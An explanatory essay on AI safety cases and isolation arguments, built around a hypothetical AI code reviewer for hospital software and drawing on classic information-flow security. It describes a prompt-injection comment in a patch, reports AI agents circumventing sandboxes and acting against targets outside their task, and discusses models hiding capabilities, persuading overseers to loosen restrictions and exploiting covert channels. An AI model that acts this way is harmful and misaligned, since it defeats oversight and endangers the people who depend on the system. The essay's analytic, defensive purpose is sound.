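# What isolation by design can and cannot establish in AI safety cases

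## Safety cases and the claim that a design prevents harm

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft, and in the past few years AI developers and government institutes have tried to work out how to write them for AI systems. An isolation argument relies on how the system is built, whereas many other arguments rely on how it behaves in tests. For example, the system may keep no memory between uses, have no network connection, or never have learned the dangerous skill. The developer reasons that the harm cannot occur, however the model behaves, because the design gives the model no means of causing it.

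Isolation arguments are appealing because, if one holds, nobody needs to know what goes on inside the model or predict how it will respond to untested inputs. But each argument applies only to a particular harm, and a design that closes every path to that harm may leave open a path to another.

### Claim, argument and evidence

The usual definition of a safety case comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the ministry's online safety guidance, quotes it: a safety case is a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for one application in one environment. A safety case for a drug pump on a hospital ward therefore does not cover the same pump in an ambulance.

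Practitioners usually divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that the developer wants others to accept, for instance that an infusion pump never delivers more than the dose a nurse has set. Evidence consists of the test results, analyses and inspection records that the developer can present. The argument, which a folder of test reports lacks, explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim.

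*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds two more components, the scope within which the case holds and the objectives it has to meet. ("Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems.) In the paper's illustrative sketch, the objective is to keep the chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The paper also puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a system counts as unsafe until someone gives a convincing argument that it is safe.

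Buhl and colleagues also insist that a safety case must be about outcomes. Meeting a design standard is a fact about the product, and using the best available tests is a fact about the process, but neither establishes that the system is safe enough. In an isolation argument, the lack of a network connection is likewise a fact about the product, so the developer must still show that it prevents harm.

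Regulators in the energy, chemical and transport industries used to ask mainly whether a plant followed the design rules. After disasters such as the Flixborough chemical explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988, critics objected that following rules gave operators little reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. Safety cases, which focus on outcomes, grew out of that criticism. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) lists healthcare and high-rise buildings among the fields that have adopted them. There is little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents, as Buhl and colleagues concede, and some engineers think they create false confidence.

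### How the form reached AI

Safety cases are attractive for AI partly because good rules are hard to write. Buhl and colleagues point out that frontier systems change quickly, that no one understands in much detail how they work, and that developers know far more about them than any regulator does. A safety case lets the developer choose its methods but requires it to defend that choice.

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute (the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), had a further reason for taking up safety cases in 2024. Models at that time lacked the abilities needed to cause certain severe harms, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so a developer could argue for safety from capability tests alone. AISI expected that argument to stop working as models improved, and wanted people to start sketching replacements early. It did not think anyone could yet write a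 full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the day. Two developers had already included the idea in their policies. Anthropic's plans for more capable models included "affirmative cases", and Google DeepMind's included a "safety case with red team validation", where a red team is a group that plays the attacker.

In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding it for success. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company was tightening its controls after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cyber testing. The next month, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind.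 It called full safety cases, which are still far off, an "aspirational north star".

卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that OpenAI's guidelines call for safety cases to cover alignment training (training meant to make the model behave as its developers intend), containment and live monitoring. A colleague then writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the case, and each of the senior leaders who review it can veto the training run. Because a new problem, such as a security flaw, can undermine a containment claim or another part of the case, OpenAI wants a plan ready for pausing every affected run.

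In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists independent verification of safety claims, and safety evidence before release, among the gaps in how the UK handles AI. AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not seek to mandate requirements for developers.

### A code reviewer at a hospital software company

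A hypothetical company makes software for hospitals. It builds an AI code reviewer that reads proposed changes to the software (patches) and approves or rejects them. The patches come from outsiders, and the reviewer has to read each one alongside the company's private code to judge it. Approved patches go to a build system, which assembles the finished software and ships it to hospitals.

The reviewer is built around a language model. What the model learned in training is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Its information about the current task comes from its context window, the text it can process at one time. Here the window contains the company's instructions, the private code, the patch, and anything the model has written so far in the session. The reviewer is also an agent, meaning that it works towards a goal over many steps and chooses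 each step based on the last. It acts through tools, which are programs the model can call. One tool searches the code, and another runs the company's tests.

The company has taken three precautions. It runs the reviewer in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, programs and connections the software inside can reach, and this sandbox has no network access. The reviewer retains nothing from a session after it ends. The company also excluded malware (harmful programs) and texts about how to write it from the model's training data.

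A model that reviews code reads everything as text in the same context window, and it does not reliably distinguish its employer's instructions from material it should only inspect. Security researchers call it prompt injection when text in that material acts on the model as an instruction. For example, an outsider might include a comment in a patch claiming that the security team has already cleared the change and that the reviewer should approve it. A human reviewer would check with the security team, but the model may simply approve the change.

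Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worked through a similar example in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that operate alongside people, wants a general-purpose AI agent to write its product code. They found that companies in RobotCorp's position would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which they could build into their own, but that frontier developers do not currently make such cases available. The hospital company trained its own model, so it does not need a safety case from another developer, but it must supply all the evidence itself.

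### Inability, control, trustworthiness and deference

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer can make into four families, which it illustrates with reasons to believe that a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber might be an infant (inability), he might be in jail (control), or he might be someone who does not steal (trustworthiness). Or the head of the security service might give her word that the diamond is secure, and everyone else accepts her judgment (deference).

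An inability argument has to hold in any realistic setting, including one where the model runs on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. To support it, a red team first works out how the model, or someone using it, could cause the harm if nothing held them back. The team then designs proxy tasks, which are safer tasks that a model capable of causing the harm should be able to do. The developer fine-tunes the model by training it further on these tasks, typically with human demonstrations, and shows that it still fails. Fine-tuning is needed because ordinary questions may not bring out an ability the model has, and a sufficiently advanced model might hide what it can do. The developer also has to argue that the model will not gain the ability later, and that the red team is about as inventive as the people and models it stands in for. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl,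 Korbak and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for an argument of this kind about cyberattacks.

In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model might do harm if unrestricted, and relies on restrictions to prevent it. Clymer and colleagues have the developer assume that some of the models and users pursue the best strategy they have for causing the harm. The red team then tries to show that none of these strategies gets past the restrictions. The argument also depends on the weights being secure, because someone who stole them could run the model without restrictions.

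Trustworthiness arguments concern what the model would do if it had a clear opportunity to cause harm. The developer tests its behaviour widely and then has to argue that the good behaviour will continue in use, even though the inputs may differ from those in the tests and the model may have behaved unusually well while being tested. Deference, where people accept the word of a credible AI adviser that another system is safe, was still in the future when Clymer and colleagues wrote. They expected developers to move through the families in order, from inability to deference, as systems grew more powerful.

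Sandboxing is a form of control because the safety argument depends on the sandbox staying in place. Compartments, which divide a system into parts with separate data, permissions and credentials so that one failure stays local, are also a form of control. So is the reviewer's forgetting, at least if it depends on the surrounding service to delete each session. Clymer and colleagues use "isolation" only for sandboxing, and their version requires that the model have only a few intended channels to the world and be unable to do unacceptable harm through them. They rate it highly for practicality and for the confidence it could give, but doubt whether it suits very useful systems, because most intellectual work requires contact with the world.

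Capability removal (keeping knowledge, skills or tools out of a system, or taking them out later) appeals to the model's inability to cause harm. But Clymer and colleagues classify it as control, both when developers filter the training data and when they erase knowledge afterwards. This is apparently because the developers they describe keep checking whether the model can relearn the dangerous facts, and erase them again if it does, so the safety comes from continued supervision. The hospital company's training data would support an inability argument only if the model stayed ignorant of malware in every realistic setting, including one where somebody fine-tunes it or puts the missing material into its context window. If the ignorance lasts only while the company supervises the model, the argument is a control argument, and the company has to show that its supervision works.

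Sorting arguments this way shows which assumption failed when something goes wrong. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity evaluations in which the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, circumvented controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The assumption that failed was about control, namely that those barriers would hold against those models. The episode also makes a cyber inability argument about them very hard to sustain. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that staff deliberately gave agents internet access for a cyber test, and that in a small number of runs the agents used it to act against real targets outside their task. The agents did not need to break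 out to get this access. The assumption that failed was about trustworthiness, because the staff had relied on the agents to keep to the task.

Developers generally combine the families. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, pairs training that should make a model well-behaved with monitoring and access control that should limit the damage if the training fails. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sandboxes during research, followed by alignment tests and close monitoring once the company's own staff use the model. Combining safeguards is sensible engineering, but it can make it hard to see which layer is supposed to support which claim.

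### Two claims about one design

The hospital company claims, based on its precautions, that the reviewer "cannot leak our code" and "cannot harm hospitals".

A security engineer would ask what each claim protects, and would probably answer in terms of three standard properties. Confidentiality means that secret information does not reach anyone unauthorized to have it; here, a competitor does not get the company's private code. Integrity means that untrusted sources cannot change a trusted result, so the outsider who wrote a patch cannot steer the reviewer's verdict on it. Availability means that a system works when people need it. If a flood of junk patches delays an urgent repair to a hospital's software, availability has failed, even though nobody has stolen or altered anything. A usable claim also names the asset and the adversary, as these examples do.

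"Cannot leak our code" is close to a confidentiality claim. The asset is the code, and the adversary is presumably anyone outside the company. The lack of network access and the lack of memory between sessions are both clearly relevant to this claim.

The claim "cannot harm hospitals" covers several properties. A ward could end up running faulty software because an outsider manipulated the reviewer's verdict, because a necessary repair was delayed in the queue, or because the reviewer missed a bug, even with no attacker involved. The company deliberately built the route from the reviewer to the hospitals so that approved patches could reach them.

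Much of that route lies outside the sandbox. In military practice, where part of a system has its own safety case, ASEMS requires engineers to reconcile it with the case for the whole. Clymer and colleagues likewise have developers assess what each subsystem could do by itself and then what several could do in combination. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and Paterson, 2025) advocates a whole-system approach to every kind of AI. The reviewer might look harmless in its sandbox, and an inspector who trusted the approvals might think the build system harmless too. The company offers the same precautions as grounds for both of its claims, so we need to determine which claim the design supports.

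## The premises of an isolation argument

We need to state what an isolation argument assumes before we can tell which of the company's two claims its design supports. The version from Clymer and colleagues assumes that the system has only a few intended channels to the world and that it cannot cause the unacceptable outcome through them. Their example is an air-gapped system (one with no connection to outside networks) that can interact only with a few trusted developers.

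A channel is any way in which information or effects pass between two parts of a system or out of it. Both halves of the argument contain assumptions that can fail separately. Written out, there are six premises:

1. The list of channels is complete.
2. Something enforces the limits on every channel.
3. The system that the developer built matches the one that the argument describes.
4. What can pass through the permitted channels is not enough to cause the harm.
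5. The trusted base (the hardware, software and people that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold) withstands this particular adversary.
6. All of this stays true as the system changes.

Premise 4 is about what the model can do with the openings it has. The other five are about the barrier around it.

### Listing the channels and enforcing the limits

The hospital company's diagram of its reviewer probably shows one way for information to leave, the verdict on each patch. But the reviewer also writes explanations that developers read and sends queries to the code search tool. Its service writes logs that other staff keep, and the test tool may run on a machine that other jobs share. An outsider who submits a patch may even learn something about the private code from how long the review takes, which would make timing a covert channel, a path that carries information although nobody built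 it to.

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, explained why such lists are hard to finish. Preventing all unauthorized use of information is a negative requirement, and to prove that a system meets it, someone has to show that they have anticipated every possible threat. They warned that a narrow focus on protection mechanisms, especially ones that are logically impossible to defeat, can lead to false confidence in the system as a whole. The shared test machine is an example of what they advised designers to minimize, because anything that several users share is a potential path for information between them.

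The classic account of enforcement is older. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer. He assumed that some of them would write malicious programs. His answer was the reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what its user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

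- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it.
- It is small enough for engineers to analyse and test completely.

Anderson then assessed a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system, against these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and the operating system ran mostly with this memory check suspended. The operating system could not itself serve as the monitor, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to analyse completely. The hospital company could repeat this mistake by confining the reviewer carefully and then giving it a search tool that runs outside the sandbox and can open any file in the company.

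Saltzer and Schroeder call Anderson's second requirement complete mediation, meaning that the system checks every access to every object for authority. They applied it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. A sandbox that blocks the network during reviews but opens it for a few minutes to fetch updates does not meet this requirement. They were also wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since the permission may have changed. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), which examines agent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, similarly treats containment in AI sandboxes as a rule that the whole system has to keep enforcing, even when an agent finds a new vulnerability or a configuration mistake opens a route.

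### The description, the trusted base and later changes

An argument about a design applies to the real system only if the two match. Anderson therefore asked for both a proof that the abstract design was secure and a demonstration that the implementation corresponded to it before anyone certified a system. If one firewall setting were wrong, the hospital company's claim about the sandbox would be false even though its diagram was correct.

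Anderson also acknowledged that the reference monitor concept assumes that the system identifies every user correctly, guards and locks protect the machines, communications are secure and the hardware works. It assumes honest builders too. He worried that someone who wrote or maintained the software could leave a "trap door", a hidden way past the controls, so he wanted staff with security clearances to write the security functions in a secure environment.

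For the code reviewer, the trusted base includes the sandbox software, the kernel (the core of the operating system), the processor, and the engineers who administer them. Some of these parts have a poor security record. The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) says that sandboxes provide strong isolation but have documented vulnerabilities. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) cites Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that let a program gain privileges it should not have had and that existed for nearly a decade before it was disclosed. The company's test tool also runs code from the patches, so the sandbox has to withstand attacks from outsiders who submit patches as well as from the model.

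Any of these premises can become false over time. Traditional safety cases assume that the approved configuration will not change. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that this assumption fails when an application depends on another company's model, which may change without notice. The hospital company avoids that problem because it trained its own model. But somebody will eventually update the sandbox, or add a tool that posts review comments to the staff chat, and the list of channels will be out of date. Clymer and colleagues limit a safety case to a deployment window, a fixed period that a developer can extend only after a reassessment.

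### What may pass through the permitted channels

Saltzer and Schroeder use "complete isolation" only for systems whose compartments exchange neither information nor control. A code reviewer isolated this way would be useless, because no one would receive its verdicts. So the company has to argue that the verdicts themselves cannot cause the harm.

Whether the system's permitted outputs can be assumed safe depends on the harm. A bare "approve" or "reject" reveals very little of the company's private code, so the premise looks at least plausible for the claim "cannot leak our code". It is false for "cannot harm hospitals", because one wrong approval is enough to cause harm, even with a perfect sandbox.

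This premise also depends on what the model can do, a question that isolation seemed to avoid. In Clymer and colleagues' framework, developers support a control argument with the same steps as an inability argument, including proxy tasks and fine-tuning. The isolation argument therefore includes an inability argument, and the developer must do this work, unless the permitted channel is so narrow that nobody, however clever, could cause the harm through it.

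### Design arguments and behavioural testing

Testing the model is a weak alternative to meeting these demands because testing shows little by itself, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. If engineers run a system for some number of hours and see no failures, then without other information, the best prediction is that it has about a 50–50 chance of running for the same number of hours again without failing. By the same reasoning, if the reviewer judges 10,000 test patches without a wrong approval, it has roughly even odds of judging the next 10,000 without one.

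For severe harms, the amount of testing required becomes impossible. Commercial aircraft must have no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion hours, and showing that by testing alone would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once. The tests would also have to be a random sample of real use. Such a sample is difficult to get for an aircraft, and the idea hardly makes sense for the code reviewer, because an attacker does not write patches at random.

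Attempts to break in have a related weakness. Anderson discussed the "tiger teams" of his time, experts who tried to defeat a system's security, and concluded that if a team failed, the only thing anyone could say was that the security of the system was unknown. (No known team had failed.)

Aviation engineers can infer more from testing because they understand the design. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers who are 95% confident that a system contains no faults can expect a failure-free test to be followed by about ten times as many failure-free hours. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this kind of understanding infeasible for AI models, whose inner workings are opaque. They recommend trusting the model as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler components that engineers can analyse in the ordinary way, such as a sandbox. I think the best reason to take isolation arguments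 seriously is that they move the burden of proof from the model, which nobody understands, to a component that people know how to study.

Moon and Varshney take this idea furthest. They worked on PocketFlow, a small agent framework, which is software that turns a model's outputs into actions such as opening a file. Their proof treats the model as a procedure that may return any action from a fixed set of four types. They prove that the framework allows only the effects its policy permits, whatever sequence of actions the model returns. The proof is written in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks proofs mechanically. The agent can read files only inside one designated folder, call only approved tools, and take only a limited number of steps.

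The proof doesn't depend on the model's motives, so it holds whether the model is honest, has been manipulated or has harmful goals. It also doesn't depend on a failure rate measured in a sample of tests. Moon and Varshney compare it to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop by gravity when active control is lost.

They make clear that every effect available to the agent has to pass through the verified framework, and that the policy has to capture what people actually want to prevent. The proof does not cover whether the agent's words are true or manipulative. In their experiments, language models wrote the formal specifications. In one case, the template did not fit the agent program, and a model that could see the program's code left the relevant entry blank. The safety condition then applied to nothing, so it was trivially true. Dafny accepted the proof and the specification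 passed all three of their quality checks, but the effect in question would have gone unmonitored.

### Adding up the doubts

An isolation argument concludes that a harm cannot occur, which sounds like a probability of zero. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why it is not. An argument gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that the argument is sound, and people who want the actual probability have to allow for the chance that it is flawed. For an isolation argument, with the bar read as "given that", their formula becomes:

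P(harm) = P(harm | premises hold) × P(premises hold) + P(harm | some premise fails) × P(some premise fails)

No probability exceeds one, so dropping two of the factors can only make the right-hand side larger. That leaves a simpler limit:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm | premises hold) + P(some premise fails)

Suppose the design is perfect on its own terms, so that the first part is zero, and each of the six premises has a 1% chance of being false. Adams and Levine's *On the uncertainties transmitted from premises to conclusions in deductive inferences* (1975) states a theorem that the uncertainty of a validly drawn conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. The chance that some premise fails is therefore at most 6%. If the premises fail independently, it is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 5.9%.

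Both calculations are in use. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for writing safety cases more strictly, multiplies the confidence in independent subclaims. Where the reasoning is not strictly deductive, it uses the sum of the doubts as a sound but often very conservative upper limit on the overall doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies both methods to a safety case about cyber misuse.

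In practice, the premises may well fail together, since an engineer who rushes the sandbox settings may also rush the list of channels. In the extreme case, where all six are always false together, the chance that any is false falls to 1%. *AI Sandboxes* (2026), which profiles test environments on fifteen dimensions, uses a weakest-link rule to limit what a reviewer may infer. Even that rule would be too lenient for an isolation argument, because the conclusion can be less certain than any of the six premises, even when each looks solid.

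The 6% is an upper bound on the probability of harm. The real figure may be far lower, because a sandbox can have a flaw that nobody ever exploits, but the developer needs evidence for that as well. Buhl and colleagues' sketch uses a target of one in ten million per year. If the chance of a failed premise in a given year is 6%, meeting that target requires the chance that a failed premise leads to a catastrophe to be below about one in 600,000. If the developer relies on the premises alone, each can have at most about a one in 60 million chance of failing, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would support that figure for a list of channels.

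I made up the 1% figure, but it is not obviously pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed arguments are never retracted. They also answer the objection that extra uncertainty could just as well lower the estimate. When an argument puts the risk near zero, the estimate has almost no room to fall, so any large correction must raise it.

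They do suggest adding a second argument that does not depend on the first. The hospital company could have an engineer examine every approved patch, so that a bad one would have to get past both the reviewer and the engineer. This helps only to the extent that the two are independent, and an engineer who accepts the reviewer's explanation without checking it adds very little.

### More capable models

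Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable, because it rests on whether ordinary, deterministic code matches its specification. This is true of the theorem, but they exclude kernel vulnerabilities and hardware faults from it, and how much those matter depends on the skill of whoever is looking for them.

The premises that the list of channels is complete and that the built system matches its description concern only the system. Their truth does not depend on which model runs inside, although a weak model may never find a channel that the designers missed. The premises about the permitted channels and the trusted base also depend on how capable the adversary is, so either can become false if the company switches to a more capable model, even if the sandbox's code stays the same.

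The explanations that the reviewer writes for developers are just comments if the model is weak, but a much stronger model might use them to talk a developer into relaxing a restriction. Clymer and colleagues mention persuasion as a way around controls that does not depend on knowing any particular facts. The safety of the trusted base also depends on the model's capability. A kernel flaw that people overlook for a decade does no harm if the model cannot find it either. But in 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them, so developers of frontier systems can no longer assume that their models are too weak to try.

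Clymer and colleagues thought that a red team could keep up with moderately capable systems because it knows the countermeasures, can try one attack after another and can use AI itself. However, a system with superhuman abilities might devise evasion plans that no red team had considered. When they wrote in 2024, they could still point to a wide margin of error because GPT-4 seemed far from able to steal its own weights.

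Their rating of "strong" for practicality means that a frontier company could put the argument together within a year without fundamental research, and "strong" for maximum strength means that, at its best, the argument could bring the risk of catastrophe below an acceptable level without any other argument. For scalability, they give "weak" in the summary of ratings but "moderate" in the heading above their explanation. Only "weak" fits the explanation, because a moderate rating requires that the argument can cover systems able to automate at least half of all cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, in at least one of the ten largest economies. Isolated systems lack the contact with the world needed to do that.

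So their low rating is about usefulness, and it would stand even if no model ever escaped from a sandbox. A developer can make an isolated system more useful by giving it more or wider channels, but that makes it harder to argue that nothing harmful can pass through them. Moon and Varshney find the same trade-off in their proofs: the guarantee weakens as the interface widens, and it provides little assurance if the interface includes a general-purpose command line. The hospital company will face this trade-off as soon as someone suggests that the reviewer should repair faulty patches instead of just rejecting them, because its permitted output would then include code that runs in hospitals.

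## Confidentiality, integrity and the direction of information flow

The hospital company's two claims concern information flowing in opposite directions. Its private code must not reach competitors, and outsiders must not influence the verdict that hospitals rely on. Most of the tools for separating the two directions date from 1973 to 1982 and apply to an AI code reviewer with few changes.

### Noninterference

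Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined what it means for one group of users to have no effect on what another group sees. They modelled a system as a machine that has a state, takes commands from users and shows each user some output. Group A does not interfere with group B if, for every sequence of commands, everyone in B would see the same output if A's commands were removed and the rest were run from the same starting state.

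For confidentiality, A is the group with the secrets and B is the observer who may not have them. The condition is shorter for a program that takes all its input at once. Write h for the secret input, l for the public input and O(h, l) for what the observer sees. The program is noninterfering if

O(h, l) = O(h′, l) for all secrets h and h′ and every public input l.

Changing the secret doesn't change what the observer sees, so the observer learns nothing about the secret by watching. In the hospital company's case, h is the private code, l is the patch, and the observer is the outsider who submitted the patch. Nothing has leaked if the company could replace its code with completely different code and the outsider would still get the same response to the same patch.

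This condition is demanding because it covers behaviour as well as data. Kammüller (2024), in *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II*, gives the example of a public map of air traffic. Planes fly around certain security-critical locations, and the list of these locations is secret. Restricting access to the list does not keep it secret, because a plane leaves its planned route exactly when the next location on that route is critical, so anyone who watches the map can reconstruct the list. Kammüller's solution is to show the plane on its planned route and hide its real position.

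Noninterference is also unusual because nobody can find a violation by looking at a single run. Whether one run is acceptable depends on what the system does in others. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2008) contrast it with rules such as "the system may not write to the network after reading from a file", which an engineer can check in one log. The hospital company therefore can't establish noninterference by reading the reviewer's logs. It would have to submit the same patch against two versions of the private code and compare the responses. If the model chooses its words partly at random, the company would have to compare how often each response occurs with each version.

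Goguen and Meseguer did not deal with identifying users, with faults, or with an observer who infers a secret by combining facts that the system may properly reveal. They also assumed that the modelled output includes everything a user learns from the system. If the company's model of the reviewer leaves out how long a review takes, a proof of noninterference will not cover timing. The proof therefore still needs the premise that the list of channels is complete.

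### The same formula for integrity

Nothing in the formula depends on h being a secret. Li, Mao and Zdancewic, in *Information Integrity Policies*, write it out again with different labels. Let t be the trusted input, u the untrusted input and T(t, u) the trusted output. Integrity, in the sense of freedom from untrusted influence, requires that

T(t, u) = T(t, u′) for all untrusted inputs u and u′ and every trusted input t.

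*Unifying Facets of Information Integrity*, by Birgisson, Russo and Sabelfeld, uses an airliner to illustrate why the direction of information flow matters. Nothing passengers do on the entertainment system may affect the autopilot, because interference could be fatal, but the autopilot can safely send the estimated time of arrival to the passengers' screens.

Engineers had rules for both directions of flow before they had the formula. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) provided the model behind the best-known rules for secrecy. A program may read data at or below its own level of secrecy and write data at or above it, so information can only move towards greater secrecy. *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (Biba, 1977) reversed these rules to protect integrity. Under its strictest policy, a program may not read data less trusted than itself or write data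 more trusted than itself, so information can only move from more trusted to less trusted data.

Suppose the company applies the Bell–LaPadula rules to its reviewer. The private code is secret, the patch is public, and the reviewer runs at the secret level. The reviewer may read the patch because the rules always permit reading less secret material, but they do not limit how the patch affects the reviewer's judgement. Under Biba's rules, a trusted reviewer could not read the patch.

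The table shows what happens if the company blocks everything that leaves the sandbox except the verdict.

| Flow | What is lost | Effect of the block |
|---|---|---|
| From the private code to an outsider | Confidentiality | Stops the leak, apart from what the verdict reveals |
| From the patch to the verdict | Integrity | None, because the patch must come in and the verdict must go out |
| From the reviewer's own mistake to the verdict | Correctness | None, because the mistake began inside |

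To get both protections, the company must give each item two independent labels, one for secrecy and one for trust. In lecture slides on computer security, Ray (2018) explains that if one label stands for both, the two sets of rules conflict and nothing can flow between levels. No program could then use both the private code and the patch.

Even with the right labels, rules about reading and writing are only a means of preventing illegal information flows. Purdue University's slides *Non-interference and Non-deducibility* point out that Bell–LaPadula describes access controls that prevent such flows but doesn't define what it means for a system to have none. Noninterference supplied that definition. A system can also follow the rules and still leak information through covert channels, which Sandhu's *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* places outside the scope of these controls.

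### Why integrity requires trust in the program

The two formulas mirror each other but place different requirements on the program. The slides for Purdue University's *Integrity* point out that a program cannot leak a secret it has not read, but it can introduce bad information without reading any.

Li and colleagues describe a program that is supposed to store a file handle (a number that identifies an open file) and return it later. A malicious version subtracts the number from itself and returns zero. This result depends on no untrusted input, so the program passes an automatic check of its information flows even though the result is wrong. If the number had been a secret, the same trick would have protected it. They compare this to shredding a document, which only makes the document's secrets safer. They conclude that checking flows can keep data confidential even when the code is untrusted,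 but gives no assurance about any result that untrusted code returns.

This limits isolation arguments like Moon and Varshney's, which make no assumption about what the model returns. They cannot show that the reviewer's verdict is sound, because the model could return "approve" even when it should not. To show that, the company has to give reasons for trusting the model's judgement or have something else check the verdict.

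### Useful work on untrusted text

Integrity noninterference also rules out much of what people want from language models. Suppose an assistant summarizes emails from strangers, and a manager treats the summary as trusted. The formula requires the summary to be the same whatever the strangers wrote. A good assistant violates this whenever two emails, u and u′, need different summaries, because T(t, u) then differs from T(t, u′).

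The code reviewer is in the same position, since its verdict has to depend on the patch. The verdict also has to depend on the private code, because the same patch might be harmless in one program and disastrous in another. If the outsider learns the verdict, the reviewer therefore violates noninterference in both directions. This is by design, because a reviewer that satisfied both formulas would give every patch the same verdict.

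The company wants a patch to affect the verdict through its merits as code, not through a comment addressed to the model. Noninterference can't express that distinction because any dependence violates it. One response is to protect something narrower than the final answer. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) uses labels to stop untrusted text from changing an AI agent's plan, but accepts that the text may still influence the data the agent processes.

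Another response is endorsement, a deliberate step in which a program checks untrusted data and relabels it as trusted. In Li and colleagues' example, a program accepts data from the internet after verifying a digital signature. The automatic check can reject an endorsement by code that has no authority to make it, but it will not catch authorized code that endorses data that should not be trusted.

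The hospital company's reviewer is an endorsement step. Patches arrive untrusted, and those the reviewer approves become software that the build system trusts. The integrity of that software depends on the reviewer's judgement, which no information-flow rule measures.

### Influence and correctness

A result can be free of untrusted influence and still be wrong. Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, separate the two kinds of damage. Contamination is untrusted information that reaches a trusted output. Suppression is the loss of information about what the correct output would have been. They show that neither implies the other, using a program whose only job is to pass on a trusted message t:

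- If the program outputs t with the attacker's text u attached, there is contamination but no suppression, because the whole of t is still there.
- If it flips some bits of t at random, there is suppression but no contamination, because no attacker had any input.
- If it flips the bits of t that the attacker's text u picks out, there is both.

An explanation from the code reviewer that gives an accurate analysis but also repeats the attacker's comment in full is contaminated, though no information is lost. Suppression can also occur without contamination, as when the reviewer overlooks an error in a dose calculation and reaches a wrong verdict that nobody influenced. The confidentiality counterpart of contamination is leakage. Clarkson and Schneider found no meaningful counterpart for suppression and concluded that the classical symmetry between confidentiality and integrity was incomplete.

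Birgisson and colleagues also note that a system can damage integrity without any outside interference, just by computing its data incorrectly, so enforcing integrity in a strong sense means proving that the program is correct. Protecting secrecy can even make a system's output incorrect, as in Kammüller's air traffic map. After the repair, observers learn nothing about the critical locations because the map shows a plane somewhere it isn't.

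Li and colleagues place data invariants, conditions that good data always meets, between freedom from influence and full correctness. For example, a calendar entry should not give the date as 32 June. A wrapper around the program can check each output, pass it on if it meets the condition, and otherwise substitute a value known to be good. The hospital company could use a wrapper that treats anything other than a clear "approve" as a rejection. But a computer must be able to decide whether the condition holds, and "this patch is safe for hospitals" is not such a condition. If the company had a program that could decide whether a patch is safe, it would not need the reviewer.

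Li and colleagues give a version of the formula for availability, in which outputs that must always be available may not depend on inputs that might fail to arrive. They consider this condition necessary for some applications but not sufficient, because the hardware and the power supply also have to work. The integrity formula does not guarantee availability. Birgisson and colleagues' version compares only runs that finish, so a patch that made the reviewer hang forever would not violate it.

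### The confinement problem

That leaves "cannot leak our code", the claim that the company's precautions seemed to fit best. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program, the service, on confidential data. Even if the service can touch nothing except what the customer gives it, it may do its job badly, or it may pass the data to its owner. For bad work, Lampson saw no general technical remedy short of certifying the program, but noted that the customer at least has the incorrect outputs as evidence. A leak usually leaves no sign. (The evidence is less of a comfort to the hospital company, which might first encounter it as a malfunction on a ward.)

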